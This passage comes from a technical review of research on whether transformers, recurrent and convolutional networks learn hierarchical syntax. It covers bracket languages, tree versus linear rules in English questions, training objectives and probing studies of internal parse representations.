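High scores on the reversal languages are also weak evidence, because a network can reject many bad strings without comparing any symbols. A network that only checks whether a marked string has a single marker with equally long halves would accept every correct string and reject nearly every random one. It would also reject about two thirds of the strings with a single edit, namely those with an insertion or a deletion. Its accuracy would therefore be at least about 92 per cent, close to the best result of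 95. For Unmarked Reversal, checking only that the length is even would give about 79 per cent, compared with 63 for the transformer's best run.

Butoi and colleagues' results differ from the earlier results of Delétang and colleagues. On Even Pairs, transformers had the better inductive bias and recurrent networks struggled, the reverse of the earlier finding. The ranking of the networks also changed on reversal, but not on stack manipulation. As strings grew longer, accuracy often fell sharply in the earlier experiments, whereas the loss of Butoi and colleagues' networks usually stayed stable. How well a network seems to extend a rule depends partly on whether the task is to produce an answer or to judge a given one.

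The transformers' low scores on the benchmark may reflect the choice of position embedding as well as the difficulty of the languages. Butoi and colleagues used only sine and cosine embeddings, which Yao and colleagues had already found to work badly on bracket strings longer than those in training.

### Brackets: length and depth

The standard tests of nesting use Dyck languages, which consist of well-nested brackets. Dyck-($k$, $m$) has $k$ kinds of bracket, and at most $m$ brackets may be open at once. The last row of the table above is for Dyck-(2, 3), which is regular. A transformer can represent this language, and the test strings were longer than the training strings but no deeper, yet the best transformer reached only 82 per cent. Its errors were most common on strings one or two edits away from a correct one.

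Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026), in *Unraveling Syntax*, found the opposite pattern: length did little harm, and depth did a great deal. They trained small transformers to predict the next token of strings from a bracket grammar with these rules and probabilities:

$$L_0 \to (\,L_1\,)\ [0.7], \quad L_0 \to L_0\,L_0\ [0.3], \qquad L_1 \to (\,L_1\,)\ [0.8], \quad L_1 \to a\ [0.2].$$

After training the model to a very low loss, Schulz and colleagues gave it two kinds of unusual but grammatical context. One repeated the unit $(a)$ many times, which makes the context longer but not deeper. The other consisted of more and more opening brackets, which make it deeper. The model's predictions stayed close to the correct probabilities in the shallow contexts, but in the deep ones the error grew with depth. Putting another string before the deep part, even an ungrammatical one, made little difference.

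Rarity alone doesn't explain this contrast, because the model handled the far rarer contexts. Fewer than one in ten million strings from the grammar begin with ten copies of $(a)$, while about 13 per cent begin with ten or more opening brackets.

The deep test also doesn't require the model to remember the depth. After any opening bracket, however deeply nested, the next token is another opening bracket with probability 0.8 and $a$ with probability 0.2. A model could predict this from the last token alone, so the model's error means that unfamiliar depth disturbs a prediction that shouldn't depend on depth. Closing the brackets would be a harder test because it does require a count. Schulz and colleagues conjecture that suitable weights exist even for a transformer with two layers and two heads, at least up to a very large depth, and that gradient descent fails to find them.

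The two bracket experiments set different tasks. To recognise a string of 500 brackets, a transformer has to check every bracket at positions it has never seen. In the experiment by Schulz and colleagues, the model predicts the next token, which depends much less on what came before when the context is a run of complete $(a)$ units. Their model also has a fixed window of 256 tokens, so it never handles positions beyond that range. Success on long shallow contexts in their test is therefore compatible with failure on long shallow strings in the recognition test.

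Schulz and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1 Instant, a commercial language model that newer models have since replaced, on ten arithmetic expressions. It solved all five long expressions without deep nesting but only two of the five with seven levels of nesting, though this is a very small sample. GPT-5.1 Thinking, which reasons at length before answering, solved all ten. It may have written out intermediate results or used a calculator, either of which would give it steps and memory that a single pass through the layers lacks.

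### How much the set-up matters

In *Learning Bounded Context-Free-Grammar via LSTM and the Transformer* (2022), Shi, Gao and colleagues argue that accuracy in recognising strings is a poor way to compare networks. They studied grammars with limited recursion, including bracket strings with up to 20 kinds of bracket and up to 40 brackets open at once. For each setting, they trained on 50,000 strings and normally tested on another 50,000 of the same kind, so their experiments mainly measure learning within the range of the training data.

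They also trained the networks with much more information than a label. After each token, the network had to predict the next symbol, the state of a stack machine processing the string, and the full contents of its stack. In one version, they divided the network's internal vector into segments and assigned each segment to one place in the stack. In another, they did not constrain how the network arranged the information.

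LSTMs and transformers tracked the stack about equally well with separate segments, but the LSTM did much worse without them. Shi and colleagues repeated the comparison on SCAN, a set of simple commands such as "jump left and turn opposite left", where the network had to predict the parser's stack. The table gives the percentage accuracy of these predictions for networks with vectors just large enough for the task and with vectors four times that size.

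| Network | Segments, small | Free, small | Segments, large | Free, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 91.3 | 16.6 | 91.3 | 35.0 |
| Transformer decoder | 91.0 | 76.6 | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| Transformer encoder | 99.8 | 72.4 | 100.0 | 99.3 |

The effect on large transformers was marginal, as Shi and colleagues say, but the small encoder lost 27 percentage points. The encoder has an advantage in this comparison because it has access to the whole command before predicting the first stack, while the LSTM and the decoder have only the words so far.

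The results differed for recognition, where the networks' ranking changed with details that have little to do with grammar. The LSTM's accuracy fell faster than the transformers' as strings grew longer, because the LSTM has to carry a detected error to the final token. On brackets, the two kinds of network swapped rank when Shi and colleagues used more layers and larger vectors. Training first on the stack generally improved the LSTM's recognition, especially on brackets, but made transformers worse on strings of $n$ $a$s followed by $n$ $b$s. Some networks predicted the state and stack almost perfectly but failed to tell valid strings from invalid ones.

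A network can therefore follow the nesting correctly and still get a low recognition score. This makes the negative results of Butoi and colleagues weaker evidence about parsing, but not about recognition. It can't explain the transformers' poor results in the experiments of Delétang and colleagues, which required networks to produce the answer itself rather than accept or reject a string.

### Changing the position encoding

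If position encodings cause the failures, better ones should help. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* cites a 2023 study by Amirhossein Kazemnejad and colleagues, in which left-to-right transformers handled longer inputs best when they had no position encoding. They can work without one because each token attends to a different number of earlier tokens.

Changing the positional encoding is not enough for transformers to learn some harder context-free tasks. *RoPE is Dead, Long Live RoPE* (2026) reports tests of four-layer transformers with several encodings on the 15 tasks of Delétang and colleagues. Ten were learnable, including Reverse String and Stack Manipulation. Accuracy stayed at chance under every encoding on Solve Equation and on arithmetic with or without brackets.

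Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, obtained much better results by building the nesting depth into the position encoding. Their transformer applies the same layer repeatedly and has only 280 adjustable parameters for logical formulas. Take the formula $((1 \lor 0) \land (\lnot 0))$, where $\lor$, $\land$ and $\lnot$ mean "or", "and" and "not". Each pass has four steps:

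1. The encoding counts an opening bracket as $+1$ and a closing one as $-1$, and adds these up from both ends of the string. The tokens with the highest count form the deepest parts, here $(1 \lor 0)$ and $(\lnot 0)$.
2. The network separates these parts, so that tokens in one can't attend to tokens in the other.
3. Within each part, attention gathers the tokens at the position of the operator, and a feed-forward network looks up the value. Both parts have the value 1.
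4. The values replace the parts, and everything else stays as it was.

The second pass evaluates $1 \land 1$. A formula with $d$ levels takes $d$ passes, and the network determines for itself when to stop.

Ito and colleagues proved that, with suitable weights, the network can evaluate formulas of any depth. When they trained it from random weights on formulas only one or two levels deep, it evaluated deeper ones without error. It also reached 100 per cent accuracy on modular arithmetic and on ListOps, a set of nested list operations.

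These are the strongest results on unlimited nesting by a transformer in this group of studies, but the design provides much of the structure a parser would have to find. Every expression must be fully bracketed, so the string already shows the shape of the tree, and the network only has to learn how to evaluate it. In the example grammar from the beginning, $abcde$ has no brackets, so every token has the same bracket depth. The proof also assumes that the order of the operands doesn't matter.

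### Loops and stacks inside a transformer

Repeating layers without such an encoding has helped less. Jerad and colleagues used the recognition approach of Butoi and colleagues and gained only a few percentage points on most context-free languages from extra loops and working space.

Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, looked inside looped transformers that solved longer problems than those in training. The problems included following chains of facts and combining the steps of a finite-state machine. Some networks reached the right answer without representing every intermediate state, because they had learned regularities in the task that made some steps unnecessary. None of these tasks was context-free, but the finding suggests that success on much longer strings doesn't prove a network has learned the textbook algorithm.

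Other researchers have given transformers a stack, as earlier work did with recurrent networks. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) describes transformers in which a stack replaces the attention mechanism in one or two layers. The stack starts empty. The layer processes the string one position at a time, computes an action such as a push or a pop from the vector at that position, and passes on what it reads from the stack. Because the stack at each position depends on the action at the previous one, the layer can't handle all positions at the same time, as ordinary attention can.

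*StackTrans* (2025) instead places stacks between the layers and leaves attention unchanged. The paper reports better generalisation on formal languages, and a 360-million-parameter language model that outperformed several open models two to three times its size. These results agree with the finding that stack-like memory helps with context-free tasks.

### Why success on bounded grammars is compatible with these failures

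A network can classify new sentences from a bounded grammar well and still fail on longer strings, because the two tests pose different problems. With a bounded grammar, the training sample covers every level of the tree and nearly every position that appears in the test. With longer strings, the sample doesn't determine the right answer, since infinitely many rules fit any finite set of short strings and disagree on longer ones. Adding more short strings doesn't change this, which is why the transformer did no better after 10 million training steps than after 100,000.

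A network can also solve a bounded grammar by learning its rules separately for each position and each level. A transformer that learns the same rule separately for token 3 and token 9 needs more examples but still gives correct answers. Learning rules this way fails on bracket strings longer than those in training, because nothing the network has learned about the first 40 positions applies to position 200.

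Memory and the number of processing steps also matter. Shi and colleagues found that LSTMs could keep a stack of limited size in their hidden state, without external memory, which is all a grammar with bounded nesting depth needs. A network that processes one level of nesting per layer has enough layers for a shallow grammar, but not for the 250 levels that a string of 500 brackets can reach.

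## Tests where a tree rule and a linear rule both fit the training data

Short training strings leave open what a network should do with longer ones. Researchers can also create this kind of uncertainty on purpose by training a network on examples that fit both a rule about the tree and a rule about word order. They then test it on examples where the two rules give different answers. If the training data favour neither rule, the network's answers reveal its inductive bias.

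### English questions and verb endings

The standard example is the English yes-no question. To turn "the zebra does chuckle" into a question, a speaker moves the auxiliary verb "does" to the front. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, compare two rules for this. The tree rule moves the auxiliary that belongs to the main verb. The linear rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first. In the training questions, the first auxiliary is always the main one. The test sentences have a relative clause inside the subject, as in "your zebras that don't dance do chuckle", and there the rules disagree:

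| Rule | Question |
|---|---|
| Tree | do your zebras that don't dance chuckle? |
| Linear | don't your zebras that dance do chuckle? |

The sentences come from a small context-free grammar with 75 words. Each input ends with a marker that indicates whether the network should form a question or copy the sentence. Sentences with a clause inside the subject appear in training only as copying examples. The score counts only the first word of each test question, because most networks garble the rest. The score is 100 per cent for a network that follows the tree rule and 0 for the linear rule.

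In the companion test, tense reinflection, the network must put a past-tense sentence such as "my zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense. The verb becomes "swims" if it agrees with its subject (the tree rule) and "swim" if it agrees with the nearest noun (the linear rule). In the training examples, both rules give the same form. A network with a general bias towards trees should follow the tree rule on both tasks.

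McCoy and colleagues tested only recurrent networks and tree-shaped networks, training 100 copies of each. The best ordinary recurrent network had a median score of 78 per cent on the question task, but no ordinary network scored above 5 on the tense task. The only network that followed the tree rule on both tasks (99 and 94 per cent) combined its vectors along the correct parse trees of the input and output sentences. When every sentence had the same right-branching tree, its scores fell to 5 and 7. An ordinary recurrent network scored only 35 and 0 when the correct brackets were written into its strings. The tree-shaped network could learn the linear rule equally well from unambiguous examples, so its design did not force it to follow the tree rule.

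### The middle symbol or the fifth symbol

Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What they do when in doubt*, reduced the problem to strings of two symbols and included a convolutional network. Their entire training set has four examples:

$$aaaabaaaa \to b, \quad aaaaaaaaa \to a, \quad bbbbabbbb \to a, \quad bbbbbbbbb \to b.$$

The training inputs are nested, with four matching pairs around a central symbol. The tree rule gives the innermost symbol as the answer, and the linear rule gives the fifth. The test inputs have two to six pairs. For $aabaa$, the tree rule gives $b$ and the linear rule gives $a$. The two rules disagree on only eight test strings.

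Each learner had a one-layer encoder that read the input and a one-layer decoder that wrote the output. Kharitonov and Chaabouni trained each learner 100 times from different random starts and counted the runs that followed one rule on all the test strings.

They also measured description length, which shows a preference even when no run follows a rule perfectly. After training on the four examples, the learner receives one rule's answers to the test examples in batches of four and retrains after each batch. Before each batch, they record the negative log probability that the learner assigns to the batch's answers. The description length is the sum of these values, and it is low if the learner already expects the rule's answers or learns them quickly.

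| Learner | Runs following the tree rule | Runs following the linear rule | Description length, tree | Description length, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 5% | 0% | 31.0 | 61.8 |
| LSTM with attention | 30% | 0% | 26.3 | 57.2 |
| Convolutional network | 0% | 100% | 202.6 | 0.0 |
| Transformer | 69% | 0% | 4.8 | 35.0 |

By both measures, the convolutional network was biased towards the linear rule and the transformer towards the tree rule. These biases held when Kharitonov and Chaabouni changed the size of the networks, though their strength varied. With three layers, 70 per cent of convolutional runs followed the linear rule and 56 per cent of transformer runs followed the tree rule. Transformers with token vectors of 64 or 256 numbers instead of 16 followed the tree rule in every run. Without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, only 5 per cent of transformer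 runs followed the tree rule perfectly, although the tree rule still had the shorter description length.

The transformer's result is weaker evidence for trees than the name "tree rule" suggests. On all eight strings that separate the rules, the innermost symbol is also the rarer one. A learner that ignores order and outputs the symbol that occurs only once would score perfectly on the tree rule. Attention can compare all the tokens without regard to position, so this solution should be easy for a transformer to find. The experiment shows that the transformer didn't learn the fifth-symbol rule, but it doesn't show that the transformer found the middle of the string.

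The convolutional network's windows cover three tokens, so a filter could have detected the odd symbol from the pattern $aba$ or $bab$. But the result may also have a simpler cause, because the network used learned position embeddings and the answer in training was always at position 5. It could learn to attend to that position's vector and copy the symbol there. The transformer used sine and cosine embeddings, in which neighbouring positions have similar vectors. Kharitonov and Chaabouni varied layers, sizes and dropout but not the position embeddings, so the embeddings, as well as convolution, may help explain the difference between the two networks.

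### Why this is compatible with fast learning on matched trees

Convolutional networks whose filters matched a fixed tree needed fewer examples than transformers. Those experiments measured how much data a network needs when the data determine the answer. Kharitonov and Chaabouni measured which answer a network gives when a tree rule and a linear rule both fit the training data. A network can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

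On a fixed tree, position and structure coincide, so a network that relies on position makes no mistakes. The two can be told apart only if the tree's shape changes between training and test. In the varying-tree experiments, the shape also changed within the training data, so a rule about the fifth token would have failed during training and the network would have had to learn something else. Four training strings of equal length provide no evidence against such a rule.

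The networks also had little in common beyond local filters. The network for fixed trees had the same shape as the grammar, whereas the network for the two-symbol strings had a single layer and relied on attention to carry information to the output.

Convolutional networks do not always prefer the shallower rule. In another of Kharitonov and Chaabouni's tasks, the word "thrice" before a symbol means that the symbol's output is repeated three times. After training on 36 of the 40 possible combinations, 75 per cent of convolutional runs applied "thrice" correctly to the remaining four symbols. For the transformer, ignoring the word gave a shorter description length than applying it (6 against 148), but this preference reversed with larger token vectors. A preference on one small task is therefore weak evidence about an architecture in general.

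Results for recurrent networks conflict. Kharitonov and Chaabouni's LSTMs leaned towards the tree rule on the two-symbol strings, but those trained by McCoy and colleagues scored between 1 and 5 per cent on English questions. Kharitonov and Chaabouni attribute the conflict to dropout, since they set it to 0.5 and McCoy and colleagues set it to 0.1. Dropout can be only part of the explanation, because without it Kharitonov and Chaabouni's LSTMs had no significant preference for either rule.

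### Longer training and a different objective

The first transformer results on English questions were the opposite of those on the two-symbol strings. In *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, Petty and Frank (2021) trained three-layer encoder-decoder transformers on the question task. The median score was 0.03 per cent, with almost no variation between runs. The transformers also followed the linear rule on tense and on two new tasks: inserting "not" before the main verb, and working out whom "himself" refers to in sentences such as "The boy by the king sees himself", where they mostly chose the king.

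Petty and Frank stopped training early, using performance on familiar sentence types as their guide. Murty, Sharma and colleagues argued that this was too soon in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023). They trained for 300,000 steps, long after the networks had mastered the familiar types, and average accuracy on the test questions rose from under 40 to just under 90 per cent. On the tense test, it rose from under 50 to just under 80 per cent. They named this late improvement structural grokking, after an earlier finding that networks can start to generalise long after they have memorised their training set. Most runs with an intermediate number of layers eventually passed 80 per cent, but few or no runs with very few or very many layers did.

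Murty and colleagues had also changed the training objective. Petty and Frank penalized their networks only for errors in the output sentence, while Murty and colleagues trained language models, which predict every word of the combined input and output from the words before it. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of the objective from that of training length by training transformers with five objectives for the same 300,000 steps. Only language modelling consistently led to the tree rule across their five tasks. On the question task, transformers did not learn the tree rule from encoder-decoder training, even with the longer training, or from predicting masked auxiliaries or only the first word of the question.

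Prefix language modelling can use the same network as ordinary language modelling, but its training loss covers only the output sentence. Even in its best setting, it averaged 60 per cent on questions, compared with 76 for the ordinary language model. Three of its five runs in that setting were perfect, however, so a network can learn the tree rule without being trained to predict the input.

Ahuja and colleagues found the same pattern in a two-layer recurrent network, which generalised by the tree rule when trained as a language model but not when trained as an encoder-decoder. This is probably because an encoder-decoder can copy each word from the input, whereas a language model has to predict the input itself. Knowing which noun heads a long subject helps the language model predict whether "do" or "does" follows.

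Adding a stack strengthens the preference further. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* tested language models with about 200,000 parameters, trained with early stopping. One version had a stack layer that tracks many possible sequences of pushes and pops at once. The table shows average first-word accuracy on the question task, except for Petty and Frank's score, which is a median.

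| Source | Transformer | Penalty applies to | Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petty and Frank | encoder-decoder, 3 layers | output | stopped early | 0.03% |
| Murty and colleagues | best depth | every word | stopped early | under 40% |
| Murty and colleagues | best depth | every word | 300,000 steps | just under 90% |
| Ahuja and colleagues | 12 layers | output | 300,000 steps | 60% |
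| Ahuja and colleagues | 6 layers | every word | 300,000 steps | 76% |
| *Bearing Syntactic Fruit* | 5 layers | every word | stopped early | 64.5% |
| *Bearing Syntactic Fruit* | 5 layers, one with a stack | every word | stopped early | 73.2% |

Early stopping therefore explains only part of the failure in earlier work. Language models whose training stopped early did far better than Petty and Frank's transformers, and encoder-decoders still failed after long training.

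First-word accuracy also overstates what the networks have learned. The plain transformer with early stopping produced the tree rule's complete question 0.5 per cent of the time and the linear rule's 11 per cent of the time, so most of its questions followed neither rule to the end. With the stack, it produced the tree rule's complete question 32 per cent of the time. On a version of the tense task in which every verb uses "do" or "does", the stack raised accuracy from 14.5 to 47.6 per cent, but the output still matched the linear rule slightly more often. Scores in these experiments varied widely between runs.

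### What the copied sentences reveal

The test requires training data that favour neither rule. The question examples alone meet this requirement, but the other half of the training set consists of sentences to copy, which contain indirect evidence about the tree. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, changed only the sentences to copy and trained 50 language models on each version.

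The important sentences have centre embedding, where a clause separates a subject from its verb, as in "The keys that unlock the cabinet are here". Word pairs are a poor guide to the verb's form because the nearest noun is "cabinet". In a right-branching sentence, the extra clause comes at the end and the subject stays next to its verb. When Qin and colleagues left out the copying examples or used only right-branching ones, none of the 50 models learned the tree rule. When they used only centre-embedded copying examples, most models learned it. All the models were perfect on familiar sentence types, so ordinary test accuracy did not show which ones had learned the tree rule.

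Mixed training data produced unstable results. When a tenth of the copied sentences were right-branching, for instance, the stable runs ended near 0 or near 100 per cent accuracy on the test questions. In other runs, accuracy kept swinging during training. An average of 75 per cent can therefore come from several runs that follow the tree rule perfectly and a few that don't follow it at all. Qin and colleagues suggest that structural grokking results from this competition, since models trained on data of one kind adopted a rule without the long delay.

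The variety of tree shapes also mattered. Qin and colleagues kept the number of centre-embedded sentences constant and varied the number of tree shapes among them. With fewer than 5 shapes, the models applied the tree rule to familiar shapes but not to new ones. With about 5 to 20, training was unstable. With 50 or more, the models reliably adopted the tree rule.

Ahuja and colleagues propose an explanation based on simplicity. They wrote a context-free grammar in which verbs agree with their subjects and a regular grammar in which verbs agree with the nearest noun. They scored each grammar by adding the logarithm of its prior probability, which is higher for grammars with fewer symbols and rules, to the logarithm of the probability it gives to the training data. They also scored a one-state grammar, which lets any kind of word follow any other.

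| Grammar | 12 sentence types | 120 sentence types |
|---|---|---|
| Context-free | −203 | −1,006 |
| Regular | −220 | −1,235 |
| One-state | −172 | −2,355 |

With 120 sentence types, the context-free grammar scores best because it is smaller, with 38 rules to the regular grammar's 63. It can define a noun phrase once and use it as subject or object, whereas the regular grammar has to repeat the definition. A transformer trained on these data used the verb form required by the tree rule nearly every time. With 12 types, the one-state grammar scores best, and the transformer showed no clear preference between the tree and linear rules. The ranking held under many changes to the prior. Still, the match between scores and behaviour is a correlation over a few small datasets, and it does not show that gradient descent selects grammars in this way.

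### When the evidence comes from another language

If indirect evidence in the training data causes the preference for the tree rule, removing that evidence should remove the preference. Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, using Wikipedia text instead of an artificial grammar. They filtered out sentences with a noun between the subject and its verb and sentences with deeply nested clauses, then trained GPT-2-small on 50 million tokens of one language followed by 50 million tokens of filtered English.

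With filtered text in both stages, the models chose the correct English verb form in 51 to 56 per cent of test pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In another condition, half of the first-stage text consisted of sentences containing the evidence that the filter had removed. This raised accuracy by 5.5 percentage points when the first-stage text was in English, 1.7 when it was in German, 1.0 when it was in Russian and 0.5 when it was in Japanese.

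When Yamaguchi and colleagues gave every English word piece a new identity in the second stage, the gain from English to English fell to 0.8 points, although the grammar was unchanged. This suggests that much of what the model had learned was tied to particular words. The design may exaggerate this effect, because the transformer's layers were frozen in the second stage and couldn't adapt. Each stage also lasted only eight passes through the text, so the results don't rule out a later improvement of the kind Murty and colleagues found.

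### What remains for the architecture

The same transformer design can learn either rule, depending on which sentences it copies during training. Changing the training objective moved both transformers and recurrent networks towards the tree rule. These effects are at least as large as most differences between architectures in this literature, so a transformer's score on the question task cannot be attributed to its architecture alone. Architecture still matters when the objective and data stay the same. Adding a stack helped, and the network built on correct parse trees succeeded, although it received the trees that other networks have to discover.

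There is much less evidence about convolutional networks. None of these studies of English questions trained one, so the two-symbol strings provide the only direct comparison with transformers. That comparison used only four training strings and an encoder-decoder objective, which later proved unfavourable to the tree rule on English questions. Training a convolutional language model on Qin and colleagues' mixtures would test whether it still tends to learn the linear rule when the data contain many tree shapes.

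## What trained networks compute inside

A network that gives the right answer on a test sentence may have computed it from the hidden symbols or in some other way. Researchers most often look for the hidden symbols with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some fact about the parse tree from the network's internal vectors while the network stays fixed. A linear probe only takes weighted sums of the numbers in a vector, so if it succeeds, the vectors contain the fact in an accessible form. A more powerful probe may compute the fact from the tokens by itself. Success with either kind of probe does not show that the network uses the fact.

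An experimenter who knows the grammar can also change one part of the tree behind a string and measure which vectors change. This tests what a vector depends on, but not how later layers use it. Another method compares the network's output probabilities with those of an optimal algorithm. If they agree even on unusual strings, the network computes nearly the same function as the algorithm, though perhaps by different steps.

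*The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of research on syntax in language models, reports that probes and behavioural tests are the most common methods even among the 140 papers it counts as mechanistic.

### Hidden symbols at the ends of their spans

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained text-generating transformers on seven grammars whose rules have two or three children, as in the varying-tree RHM. The hardest grammar has six levels of rules and three symbols at each level below the root, with three or four rules for each hidden symbol. Three symbols can form 36 pairs and triples, and the rules at each level use about a quarter to a third of them, so false candidates are common. Half its strings are longer than 247 tokens, and the grammar can probably generate over $10^{80}$ strings, far too many to memorise.

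The networks were the size of GPT-2 small, with 12 layers and 86 million parameters, and trained on 4.9 billion newly generated tokens. Given the first 50 tokens of a new string, the better networks completed it grammatically most of the time. Allen-Zhu and Li also measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the networks' next-token probabilities and the true ones, which is zero when the two are identical. On the hardest grammar, the divergence was 0.0046 with GPT-2's absolute position embeddings and 0.0004 with relative positions.

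One variant replaced attention with plain averages. Each of its eight heads took the mean over a fixed number of preceding tokens, between 1 and 255, regardless of what they were. This amounts to a convolution with very wide filters. Its divergence of 0.0011 was worse than that of attention with relative positions, but a quarter of the original GPT-2 design's.

Allen-Zhu and Li then trained linear probes to predict the hidden symbol above each token at every level. The table gives the probes' percentage accuracy on the hardest grammar. DeBERTa is an encoder trained to predict masked tokens.

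| Network | 1 level above the tokens | 2 levels | 3 levels | 4 levels | 5 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, absolute positions | 100 | 97.6 | 94.3 | 88.4 | 85.9 |
| GPT-2, relative positions | 100 | 97.5 | 94.8 | 92.9 | 93.5 |
| Fixed averages | 100 | 98.2 | 95.8 | 93.2 | 93.5 |
| DeBERTa | 100 | 99.6 | 96.3 | 84.0 | 77.5 |
| Untrained network | 71.3 | 49.9 | 44.6 | 59.1 | 68.6 |

The untrained network is an important baseline because its vectors still carry the tokens, and a probe can learn something from those alone. Near the root, a probe on DeBERTa scores only nine points higher than one on the untrained network. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that an encoder can fill in a masked token from perhaps 20 neighbouring tokens, so working out the upper levels would help it little.

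Although these probes could use vectors from the whole string, the vectors at a span's last token and the tokens next to it were enough to identify the symbol that produced the span and to detect that the span ended there. In the string $abcde$ from the first example grammar, this would put $P$ at token 2 and $Q$ at token 5. To combine them into root 1, the network would have to read from position 2 while processing position 5.

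The attention weights fit this description. They depend mostly on distance, but after Allen-Zhu and Li subtracted the average weight for each distance, tokens at the ends of spans attended most strongly to the nearest earlier span ends. A chart parser uses the same information to join two adjacent spans. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that the transformers largely mimic dynamic programming, the reuse of stored partial results that chart parsing relies on. They add that such a program can fill its chart in exponentially many orders, so it is nearly impossible to identify the one a network follows.

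The evidence that the networks store hidden symbols is stronger than the evidence about how they combine those symbols. The network with fixed averages can't single out span ends, because its averaging weights are the same for every string, yet the probes recovered its hidden symbols just as well. Attention between span ends therefore isn't necessary to compute the symbols this accurately, although attention that responds to the tokens did improve the predictions.

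### Masked words and span probabilities

Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, looked inside trained encoders for the quantities that a particular algorithm computes. They trained the encoders to predict masked words in text generated from a PCFG fitted to English sentences. This text has English syntax but no meaning, so the encoders could not learn cues from meaning that happen to match the parse tree. Such cues are a known problem when probing networks on real English.

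The inside-outside algorithm provably reaches the lowest possible loss on this task. It adds a top-down pass to the inside algorithm to compute how well each symbol in each span fits the words outside that span. Multiplying this result by the inside algorithm's result gives the probability that the tree contains that span with that symbol.

A 12-layer network encoded much of this information. A linear probe recovered trees from it with an average F1 score of 71 out of 100 (F1 penalises both missing and false spans). The algorithm, which is given the grammar, scored 82, and a probe on the vectors before the first layer scored below 41. Zhao and colleagues also trained probes to predict the span probabilities. A small two-layer probe's predictions had a correlation with the true values of 0.93 for two-word spans and 0.77 for ten-word spans.

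Results from a one-layer network weaken the evidence that trained networks use the algorithm. A single layer is too shallow to build long phrases step by step, yet the same correlations were 0.88 and 0.68. The one-layer network also predicted masked words almost as well as the 12-layer network, with a perplexity of 111 compared with 107. Perplexity is roughly the number of words among which the prediction remains uncertain. On this grammar, then, parsing improves the predictions only slightly, so training does little to favor full parsing.

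To check how much of the probes' accuracy came from the probes themselves, Zhao and colleagues used a control task in which every word has an arbitrary label that a probe can only memorise. On the last layer's vectors, the linear probe was 80 per cent accurate on the tree and 61 per cent accurate on the arbitrary labels. The two-layer probe scored 78 and 69 per cent. Across the network's layers, the two-layer probe usually recovered better trees than the linear probe, but part of that advantage may come from its greater capacity to memorise.

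### Making the same mistakes as an algorithm

An algorithm that is optimal for one grammar makes predictable mistakes on strings from another. In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) used these mistakes to test whether encoders compute the same function as exact inference. Their grammar generates 16-token strings from a fixed binary tree, using four symbols and rules of unequal probability, and no two parent symbols produce the same pair of children. On a fixed tree, the inside-outside algorithm simplifies to belief propagation, which passes probabilities up and down the tree.

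They then removed the correlations of the upper levels one level at a time. In the three-class grammar from the section on fixed trees, for example, root 1 has the rules $1 \to AA, AB, BC$, so the first symbol is $A$ in two thirds of cases, and the second is $A$, $B$ or $C$ equally often. Filtering keeps these frequencies but makes the two symbols independent. Root 1 now sometimes produces $AC$, which in the full grammar comes only from root 3. If the roots are equally common, $AC$ comes from root 1 twice as often as from root 3. A network that has learned the full grammar should still answer 3 for $AC$, which will be wrong two times out of three.

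The encoders had four layers, one for each level of rules. After training on the full grammar, they were as accurate on filtered strings as belief propagation for the full grammar, which is below the best possible accuracy on those strings. Encoders trained on filtered strings also reproduced the correct probabilities of the possible roots, although each training label gave only one root. In the masked-token task, the encoders' predictions still agreed closely with belief propagation on completely random strings, but with more scatter.

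During training, the predictions first resembled those of an algorithm that ignores all correlations except the one between each token and the root. They then resembled those of versions of belief propagation that include more and more levels. Networks that learned to predict masked tokens went through the same sequence but needed about 1,000 passes through the data instead of about ten.

The internal structure of the masked-token networks also matched the tree. Each token attended to its close neighbours in the early layers and to larger blocks in later layers. Probes on the first layer recovered the symbol one level up, and each further layer added roughly one level. Garnier-Brun and colleagues hand-built a four-layer transformer that performs belief propagation with similar attention patterns, but they do not present it as an exact account of the trained network.

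Masked-token training thus taught these encoders the structure at every level of the tree, which DeBERTa did not learn on Allen-Zhu and Li's grammar. However, the encoders' strings were only 16 tokens long, and each block always occupied the same positions. Most of the experiments also used a single grammar, though results on others were similar.

### Replacing a symbol or only its rule

None of these experiments included an ordinary convolutional network. The most direct comparison comes from the 2025 study by Cagnetta and colleagues of last-token prediction on fixed trees. They changed the tree behind a string in two ways:

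- In a symbol replacement, they exchanged one hidden symbol for a random one, which also changes all the tokens below it.
- In a rule replacement, they kept the symbol but drew a new rule for it, so the tokens changed and the symbol did not.

The test used the cosine similarity between the last layer's vectors before and after a symbol or rule replacement, where 1 means that the direction stayed the same. If a vector encodes the symbol but not the particular tokens that express it, the similarity should fall after a symbol replacement and stay near 1 after a rule replacement.

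The transformer went through clear stages during training. When the loss first dropped, the last layer came to respond only to changes in the token next to the target. It then became sensitive to symbol replacements one level up, then two levels up, and so on. At each stage, the similarity after a rule replacement also dipped, then recovered to nearly 1. The convolutional network showed the same pattern.

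The match is qualitative, since the published curves come from grammars of different sizes ($v=24$ and $m=6$ for the transformer, $v=32$ and $m=8$ for the convolutional network). Using the last layer also limits the test. Replacing a rule doesn't change the correct probabilities for the last token, so any network that predicts well must give nearly the same output before and after the replacement. Networks with similar curves could therefore compute different things in the layers below. For convolutional networks, the earlier experiment with synonyms in root classification is stronger evidence about those layers, because it found the same insensitivity in the second layer.

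### One local rule applied many times

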